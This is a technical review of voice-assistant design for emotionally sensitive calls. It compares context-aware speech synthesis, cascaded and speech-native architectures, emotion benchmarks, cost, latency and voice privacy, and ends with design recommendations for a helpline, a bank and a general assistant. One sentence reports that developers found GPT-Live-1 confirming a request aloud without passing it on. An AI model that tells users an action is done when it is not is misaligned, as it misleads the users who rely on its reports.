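Inworld AI's *Realtime TTS-2* (2026) describes a commercial synthesizer that takes in audio from earlier turns. The company released the synthesizer as a research preview in May 2026. In its demonstration, the synthesizer speaks the line "Okay, so what do you want to do next?" once after a joke and once after bad news. Inworld describes the first version as brighter, with a light smile, and the second as softer, slower and lower.

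That is the right kind of comparison, but the company chose the two clips. The news agency Mediafax reports another demonstration, in which Inworld's chief executive talked to the system and the system's manner of speaking changed with his tone and the subject. Inworld has published no listening test of how well the voice suits a conversation.

The feature works automatically inside Inworld's realtime sessions, where the connection keeps the earlier audio. A developer who sends each sentence to the ordinary speech service may get the same voice without the context. The history doesn't appear as a field in the developer's request, so the developer can't tell from the log whether it had any effect. Developers can also add a written direction to the text to apply a crisis preset on top of the history.

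Inworld AI's *TTS release notes* (2026) recommend TTS-2 for "directed, contextually aware delivery". According to the notes, TTS-2 starts speaking in 100 milliseconds and the faster TTS-2 Flash in 20, not counting network delay. A builder who switched to Flash to save those 80 milliseconds might lose the context-aware delivery they chose Inworld for.

### How much history to pass

Giving the synthesizer three to five turns of conversation is a reasonable starting point, because the reasoning in the COT-TTS training data covers that many. None of these studies tested how the tone changes with the number of turns. Sesame's model holds at most about two minutes of conversation, and FireRedTTS-2 supports dialogues of up to about three minutes.

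A short window is risky in a sad conversation. The user may mention her sister's death once and then talk about funeral arrangements for ten minutes. By then, the turn that mentions the death has dropped out of the synthesizer's input, and the last few turns may sound like ordinary planning. The builder could keep that turn at the start of the history, but a model trained on consecutive turns may handle the gap badly. It is safer to rely on the crisis fallback, which stays on for the rest of the conversation, and to use the history for smaller adjustments.

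### Text or audio

Text takes up much less space than audio in the synthesizer's input. At 12.5 frames per second, a 10-second turn fills 125 positions in Sesame's sequence, while its transcript might fill about 35. Text is also often enough, and audio helps mainly when the user's words don't show how they feel.

The studies here don't show whether text or audio context works better. The competition has separate tracks for each, but its proposal contains no results. Removing either of MFCIG-CSS's graphs made it perform slightly worse, but both graphs contain text and sound, so that test can't separate the effect of text from that of audio.

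Audio also makes it easier for the synthesizer to copy the user's mood. Tian and colleagues observe that most style changes in existing dialogue recordings are speakers mildly adapting to each other's prosody. A model that learned this pattern might mirror a panicked or grieving user instead of staying steady. It might also continue the tone of the assistant's own last reply, so that one overly bright sentence leads to another. A tester can check for mirroring of the user by recording the same user turn in a calm voice and a panicked one, then measuring whether the reply is faster or higher-pitched after the panicked version.

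### Added delay

The history need not add much delay. Most of it exists before the language model starts on the reply, so the synthesizer can process it in advance. Inworld reports a median time to first audio of under 200 milliseconds for TTS-2, which is fast enough for live conversation.

Written reasoning is slower because COT-TTS has to finish its transcript and plan before it makes any sound. Bian and colleagues don't report the delay. If the model wrote at the speed of the Salesforce build, a transcript and plan of only 100 tokens would add 3.4 seconds, which is longer than the silence that worried users in the AXONS tests. A small model on a fast processor could write more quickly, but the current design suits film dubbing better than phone calls.

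### Keeping the user's voice

In an ordinary cascade, only the recognizer needs the user's audio, and the system can delete the recording once it has a transcript. If the synthesizer uses audio history, the system has to keep the recording longer and may have to send it to a different company. A recording of a crisis conversation can identify the user by voice, reveal details of their health, and capture other people in the background.

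The builder should first find out whether audio history improves the tone enough to justify giving the synthesizer recordings of the conversation. If text works nearly as well, the recordings can be left out. Otherwise, the system should keep only the turns it is using, in temporary memory, and delete them when the conversation ends. Before sending audio to a vendor, the builder needs to know how long the vendor keeps recordings and whether it trains on them. Inworld's recognizer can also estimate a user's age, accent and emotional state if developers turn that feature on. Developers of a crisis assistant should leave it off unless they have a clear use for the information.

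Running the synthesizer on the builder's own machines avoids the transfer. Iribe and Kumar promised to release Sesame's models under an open licence, and Bian and colleagues plan to publish theirs. Users should still know that the assistant uses the sound of their voice, and be able to refuse without losing access to help.

### Is acted drama a good model for crisis support?

Drama is attractive as training data because it contains deaths, confessions and reconciliations, which are rare in recorded small talk, and because actors speak each line with the scene in mind. Helpline calls would be closer to the intended use, but they are confidential, and callers in distress are in a poor position to consent to having their calls used for training.

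However, the people who answer a grieving character in a film are usually relatives, lovers or enemies with feelings of their own, and they cry, argue or fall silent to serve the plot. A helpline counsellor tries to stay steady, so a model trained on drama might change its voice far more than the cancer clinicians did when they gave bad news.

The filtering makes this worse. For their final million samples and their test set, Bian and colleagues discarded lines with weak emotional expression or low volume. Their intensity formula gives 70% of the weight to arousal, so a soft, calm line is likely to score low. The filter would therefore tend to remove delivery that suits bereavement, and the test set would seldom reveal the loss because it was filtered the same way. Xue, Feng and colleagues also removed low-intensity lines from the competition's data.

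A builder could still start from a model trained on drama and adapt it. FireRedTTS-2 needed only 15 hours of one voice for its chat version, or about two and a half hours per emotion if the team divided the time equally. For a crisis assistant, an actor could record a similar amount of supportive speech in reply to other actors playing callers, with experienced helpline staff directing. The callers should include people who are panicking, angry or in tears, and the actor playing the assistant should stay calm with all of them, so that the model has examples of a voice that responds to distress without copying it.

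## Replacing the text link with a speech-native model

A speech-native model produces the spoken reply itself, so the tone doesn't depend on a separate synthesizer that receives only a line of text. For the grieving user, the system that says "Take all the time you need" has also processed her sentence about her sister's death. But it may not use that sentence to choose a tone, and several recent tests suggest that such models often respond only weakly to how a user feels.

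### The range of designs

ElevenLabs divides voice assistants into five architectures: basic cascaded, advanced cascaded, hybrid, sequential fused and duplex fused. "Fused" is its word for speech-native, and a duplex model listens while it speaks. The company sells cascaded systems and recommends them for most businesses, but its classification is useful because it treats hearing and speaking separately. The table also includes conversational synthesis and thinker–talker, a common speech-native design.

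| Design | What the language model receives | What the voice depends on | Can the conversation affect the tone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cascade | Transcripts | The text of the reply | No |
| Advanced cascade | Transcripts, sometimes with notes on the user's tone | The text and a style instruction | Yes, through the instruction |
| Cascade with conversational synthesis | Transcripts | The text and earlier turns | Yes, within the synthesizer's window |
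| Hybrid | Words and acoustic features of the user's speech | The text of the reply | No, unless the model also sends an instruction |
| Thinker–talker | The user's audio | The text and the thinker's internal signals | Yes, if those signals carry it |
| Sequential fused, one network | The user's audio | Everything in the network's input | Yes |
| Duplex fused | The user's audio, continuously | Everything in the network's input, including what the user is saying now | Yes |

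The hybrid's language model can pick up the sarcasm that misled the AXONS assistant, but its synthesizer still receives only text, so the hybrid does not solve the problem of context-blind prosody. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, describe a model of this type that receives a transcript and a numerical summary of how the user spoke. They left out speech synthesis because they consider it a largely separate problem.

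Cui and colleagues also trace how speech-native models have changed. The first ones generated only speech tokens. Later ones generated text tokens before the speech tokens, which improved their answers. In a thinker–talker model, a large network (the thinker) writes the reply as text, and a smaller one (the talker) speaks it. The talker also receives the thinker's hidden states, the lists of numbers the thinker computes while processing the conversation. These can carry information that the words leave out. Speech-native design has moved some way back towards the cascade because speech-native models still tend to answer spoken questions worse than the text models they come from. One of them, GLM-4-Voice, lost up to 20% on several question-answering tests.

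ElevenLabs concedes that fused models lead on prosody. The admission runs against its commercial interest, but the company supports it with no measurements.

### Do the models respond to how a user sounds?

*EchoMind* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test, with 1,137 scripted user lines whose words reveal nothing about the user's mood or situation. Most lines had three recordings: one in a target manner (such as sobbing or whispering), one in a contrasting manner and one in a neutral manner. A model that replied differently to the three recordings could only be reacting to the sound.

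GPT-4o rated the wording of the replies from 1 to 5. Nine of the twelve models averaged above 4 for sounding natural, but none did for taking the user's voice into account, where OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio had the highest average, 3.42. Gemini 2.5 Pro then rated how well the voice of each reply matched the user's manner and emotion. The ten models that could speak averaged between 1.40 and 3.34.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on three models with a written note describing how the user sounded. They also had three people rate a sample of the original replies.

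| Model | Voice, rated by Gemini | The same, with a written note | Voice, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 3.24 | 3.75 | 3.73 |
| Step-Audio | 3.20 | 4.04 | 4.15 |
| GPT-4o Audio | 3.34 | 4.42 | 2.49 |

The note raised every score, by as much as 1.08. These models can evidently vary their delivery more than they usually do, and much of the shortfall seems to come from failing to recognise the user's tone or to act on it. However, the human ratings are a reason for caution about the scoring method. Gemini scored the three models within 0.08 of one another on the sample, while people rated GPT-4o Audio far below the other two. They found its voice formal and its replies too long.

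The voice score also rewards mirroring the user's emotion. A model could lose marks for staying calm with a panicking user, even though calm is the right response, so the EchoMind score is a poor basis for choosing a crisis voice. Each test is a single exchange, so the results provide little evidence of whether a voice still reflects a death the user mentioned ten minutes earlier.

### Changing only the user's emotion

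*Sympatheia* includes a test closer to the example of the sister and the pizza. The user's spoken question was neutral and stayed the same, while a written prompt assigned the user one of twelve emotions. The *Sympatheia* model received the emotion as two numbers, for valence and arousal, and the six other speech-native models received a sentence such as "The user is angry."

In the table, shared wording is the average overlap between a model's replies to different emotions, where 1 means identical. The next column is the correlation between the arousal of the user's emotion and the variation in the reply's pitch. The last column is listeners' average rating of how well the reply suited the emotion.

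| Model | Shared wording | Arousal and pitch variation | Listeners' rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympatheia | 0.22 | 0.46 | 3.86 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.40 | 0.07 | 3.32 |
| Kimi-Audio | 0.38 | 0.14 | 2.95 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.65 | 0.00 | 2.56 |
| OpenS2S | 0.44 | 0.11 | 2.42 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 0.46 | 0.08 | 2.23 |
| OSUM-EChat | 0.39 | 0.04 | 2.18 |

The prompt named the emotion, so the models didn't have to detect it from subtle cues in the audio. Even so, the pitch variation of the six models other than Sympatheia hardly followed it. Sympatheia is GLM-4-Voice with extra training on about 18,000 synthetic exchanges, so those two rows compare the same architecture before and after that training. The design gave the voice access to the emotion in both cases, but it took the extra training to make the voice respond.

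Sympatheia's delivery may not always suit the user's emotion. Across the twelve emotions, it spoke faster, higher and with more varied pitch when the user's arousal was high. That suits someone with good news, but the target for panic is a slower, lower voice. This correlation pools all the emotions, so it doesn't show how Sympatheia speaks to anxious users. Some of the change in pitch may also come from the wording, which varied along with the delivery.

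The six other models did better when the user's own speech was emotional and the prompt gave no label. Qwen3-Omni's empathy score rose from 2.59 to 4.69, almost level with Sympatheia's 4.74, though Qwen3-Omni was also the judge.

### Hearing a tone without using it

In *Represented but Ignored*, Peng and Nuchged (2026) investigated why models that receive the sound of a voice make so little use of it. They looked inside four models that take in audio and answer in text, using recordings in which the same speaker says the same or nearly the same words in different ways, for example as a question and as a statement, or happily and sadly.

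For each model, they checked whether the tone survived the part that processes the audio, and then whether they could read it from the language model's internal state shortly before it answered. Finally, they compared the answers under three conditions: with only a transcript, with the audio, and with a transcript plus a written description of the tone. The share of the available improvement that the audio delivered is:

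share = (audio − transcript) / (transcript with description − transcript)

Each term is the proportion of cases the model identified correctly. A share of 100% would mean that hearing the tone helped as much as reading about it.

In seven of the eleven combinations of model and recordings, the model represented the tone internally but used only part of that information in its answers. When distinguishing questions from statements, three models used 30% to 36% of it. The fourth, DeSTA2.5-Audio, used none. Its internal states separated questions from statements perfectly, but it answered "statement" every time unless given a written description. Among the other four combinations, Audio Flamingo 3 used 92% of the information on one set of acted emotions, while Phi-4 lost much of the emotion before it reached the language model.

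Peng and Nuchged then edited the internal state directly, pushing it towards the average state for one tone. In one case, this raised the share of angry clips that Qwen2.5-Omni recognised from 37% to 100%. The edit was crude, because a strong enough push also made models mislabel some clips of the opposite kind. But it showed that the internal signal could influence the answer and normally had too little effect on it.

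This fits the gains Zhou and colleagues saw from a written note. It suggests a simple fix for a hybrid assistant, running a separate emotion recognizer and putting its result into the prompt as words. Peng and Nuchged leave open whether models that generate speech have the same weakness.

### From the thinker to the talker

Even if the thinker works out what the user needs, the talker may not express it. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *EmoOmni* that hidden states mainly preserve the meaning of the words, so emotional detail fades before it reaches the voice. The assistant may then say something reassuring in a voice that lacks warmth.

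EmoOmni's remedy is to pass the emotion to the talker as text. Its thinker describes the user's face and voice, infers what the user wants, plans a response and writes the reply. A small language model then turns the plan into an instruction for the talker, a synthesizer that accepts written instructions. EmoOmni therefore produces speech much as an advanced cascade does.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored each system's emotional approach from 0 to 2, once for its written plan and once for its speech. The table gives English results before Chinese ones.

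| System | Link to the voice | Written plan | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoOmni | Written instruction | 1.95 / 1.99 | 1.36 / 1.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with EmoOmni's talker | Written instruction | 1.98 / 2.00 | 1.42 / 1.87 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking with EmoOmni's talker | Written instruction | 1.57 / 1.86 | 1.28 / 1.81 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | Hidden states | – | 0.91 / 1.43 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | Hidden states | – | 0.93 / 1.20 |

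The two systems that rely on hidden states have the lowest speech scores, as the argument predicts. But they also skip the written reasoning, so their thinkers may have understood the user less well. A fair test would connect the same thinker to the same talker both ways, but Tian and colleagues did not run one.

Another experiment in *EmoOmni* weakens the case that hidden states are to blame. It replaced EmoOmni's talker with Llasa-3B, a synthesizer that takes no instructions, and kept the same replies. The Chinese speech score fell only from 1.67 to 1.61. Either the instructions changed the voice very little, or Gemini's scores depended more on the words than on the sound. Emotion also seems to get lost when the link is written text, since EmoOmni's scores drop between plan and speech. The paper is therefore better evidence that the last step is difficult than that hidden states are the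 cause.

### Long conversations

A conversation about a death may last half an hour, and an assistant that forgets the death halfway through will hurt the user whatever its voice is like. In *The Context Trap*, Tam, Chang and Chen (2026) compared speech-native models with cascades on 500 sales dialogues that averaged 20 turns. They ran each model once as a speech-native system and once as the text model in a cascade, using Whisper to recognize speech and Sesame's model to synthesize it. A language model then scored transcripts of the replies from 0 to 100.

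| Model | Naturalness, speech-native | Naturalness, cascade | Misunderstandings, speech-native | Misunderstandings, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Omni 3B | 28.9 | 73.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-Omni 7B | 68.2 | 82.7 | 10.6 | 2.0 |
| MiMo-Audio | 71.1 | 66.0 | 11.4 | 3.5 |

The smallest model's naturalness score fell from 51.4 to 23.9 within seven turns. It repeated itself and lost track of earlier turns, though its sound quality stayed high. MiMo-Audio was more natural and more consistent without the cascade, although Tam and colleagues conclude that speech-native versions consistently do worse. All three models did misunderstand the user more often when they answered in speech.

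These are small open models, and commercial ones have improved. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations*, GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026, scored 48.5% on a test of following instructions over several turns, up from its predecessor's 34.7%. An assistant told to "stay calm for the rest of this call" needs this ability, and the newer model still failed about half the test.

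### Cost and delay

Mairittha and colleagues compared three versions of their AXONS cascade with OpenAI's GPT-Realtime in 2025.

| System | Cost per turn | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade with a fast Thai recognizer | $0.0010 | 2–3 seconds |
| Cascade with a slower, more accurate recognizer | $0.0023 | 3–5 seconds |
| Cascade with GPT-5 as the language model | $0.0046 | 5–7 seconds |
| GPT-Realtime | $0.0154 | 4–6 seconds |

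The speech-native model cost about 15 times as much as the fast cascade and was slower. Mairittha and colleagues say its emotional prosody was better, but they didn't measure it, so their comparison doesn't show what a builder would get for the extra money.

Delays reported in other sources show that neither speech-native models nor cascades are always faster. Tam and colleagues cite 200 to 320 milliseconds for the quickest speech-native models and 2 to 5 seconds for typical cascades. In *X-Talk*, Liu and colleagues' default cascade started speaking 272 to 610 milliseconds after a 500-millisecond wait to confirm that the user had finished.

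Expressive speech can use up much of that advantage. X-Talk's default synthesizer changes emotion by switching to a different reference clip. Installing IndexTTS 2, which lets the language model set the strength of each emotion, raised the delay to 1.3–2.1 seconds. A builder who needs only a few tones can avoid the added delay by keeping the clips.

Prices have also changed since the AXONS tests. GPT-Realtime-2 costs $32 per million audio input tokens and $64 per million audio output tokens, according to The Next Web (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI abarata los agentes de voz que esperan en silencio* gives the price of OpenAI's newer GPT-Live-1.1 as $0.05 per active minute and $0.02 per standby minute, plus separate charges for any other models it calls. Assuming four turns a minute, the active rate comes to about $0.0125 a turn, which is not far below the old GPT-Realtime price and still about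 12 times the cost of the fast AXONS cascade. That cascade used an inexpensive setup, and a more expressive synthesizer might cost more.

### The newest speech-native models

GPT-Live changes the usual comparison by splitting the work between two models. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* describes a duplex model that handles the conversation and passes harder reasoning to another model. The developer chooses that second model, which can come from another company, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 开放 GPT-Live-1.1 API* (2026). This answers ElevenLabs' objection that fused models tie developers to a model that reasons poorly, at least when the handover works. Some developers told OpenAI that GPT-Live-1 had confirmed a request aloud without passing it on.

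Duplex listening could help a voice assistant respond to a grieving user, independently of pitch. According to Finance.ua's *OpenAI запустила GPT-Live*, GPT-Live can murmur to show that it is listening, or stay silent while a user thinks. To do the same, a cascade needs a turn detector that waits through long pauses.

Little public evidence shows how these models sound in sad conversations. OpenAI says developers can make GPT-Realtime-2 calm or empathetic, and Diario TI notes that the company published no test results for GPT-Live-1.1. On a voice index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, GPT-Live-1 scored 83.2, behind Phonic 1 (87.1) and Grok Voice 3.0 (86.9). ElevenLabs' Eleven Realtime Max, which belongs to a family built as a cascade, scored 77.3. These overall scores don't show which voice would suit a grieving user. GPT-Live may well respond to emotion better than the older models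 in the EchoMind and Sympatheia tests, but a builder has to test it to find out.

### What a builder gives up with the text

Liu and colleagues argue that cascades have been dismissed too early. In their view, a single network has to balance competing tasks, is expensive to train and loses some of its language model's intelligence. In X-Talk, their cascaded system, a builder can replace any component without retraining the rest. Their argument is strong on speed and control, but they report no listening test to support their claim that X-Talk's expressiveness rivals that of speech-native systems.

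Control matters most when the wrong words could do harm. A cascade can hold each sentence until it passes a safety check. A thinker–talker model also generates the text of its reply before the speech, but a builder can check that text first only if the supplier provides it in time. With other speech-native models, the user may hear the beginning of the reply before the transcript can be checked.

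The supplier may run its own checks. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches three new voice models for developers*, reports that classifiers monitor sessions on OpenAI's realtime service and can halt some conversations that break its rules on harmful content. A helpline would need to know in advance whether a caller's description of self-harm could end the call, because cutting off a suicidal person could be worse than any fault of tone.

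A speech-native model also makes the voice harder to debug. It sends no synthesizer requests that a builder could compare, so the builder can't tell from a log whether the conversation affected the tone. The paired listening test still works if the builder tells the model to end both conversations with exactly the same sentence.

### Choosing a design for three services

| Service | Start with | How the tone is set | When to reconsider |
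|---|---|---|---|
| Bereavement helpline | Advanced cascade | One approved calm preset, on from the first word | A speech-native model has fewer severe failures in listening tests, and the builder can approve its words before they play |
| Bank's phone line | Advanced cascade | A plain everyday voice, with the calm preset for deaths and distress | Callers complain about the voice or the pauses, and a speech-native model passes the bank's accuracy tests |
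| General assistant | Speech-native model with a stronger model behind it | The model's own choice, with an instruction to stay calm once a user mentions a death or crisis | The voice ignores that instruction, or the cost is too high |

**The helpline** gains least from a model that chooses its own tone, because almost every caller needs the same one. It gains more from having the words approved before anyone hears them. Price should not decide the matter. A 30-minute call costs $1.50 on GPT-Live-1.1 before any charge for the second model, compared with about 12 cents on the fast AXONS cascade at four turns a minute. Long silences would lower the cascade's cost by reducing the number of turns, but Diario TI warns developers not to count on GPT-Live's cheaper standby mode for telephone calls. The best reason to try a duplex model here is how it handles silence, which the helpline can test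 with staff playing callers before it involves anyone in distress.

**The bank** has to get names and numbers right, keep a record of what the assistant said, and recognise its own product names, all of which favour a cascade. A cascade is also cheaper. Under the same assumptions, a million five-minute calls would cost about $20,000 on the fast cascade and $250,000 on GPT-Live-1.1. A basic cascade would be enough for balances, but people also ring to close the account of someone who has died, and "I can help you with that" needs a different delivery on those calls. The system that identifies the reason for the call can also supply the label for that delivery.

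**The general assistant** handles jokes, arguments, recipes and occasional bad news, so no single preset suits every conversation, and users notice slow turns and awkward interruptions. A speech-native model is a reasonable first choice. Given the Sympatheia results, its builder should not assume that it will soften its voice when a user mentions a death. The builder can test this by giving the calm instruction after a cheerful conversation and after a sad one, and having people listen to both. If the voice stays bright, the assistant should pass sad conversations to a cascade that uses the approved preset, in a voice as close as possible to the assistant's usual one.
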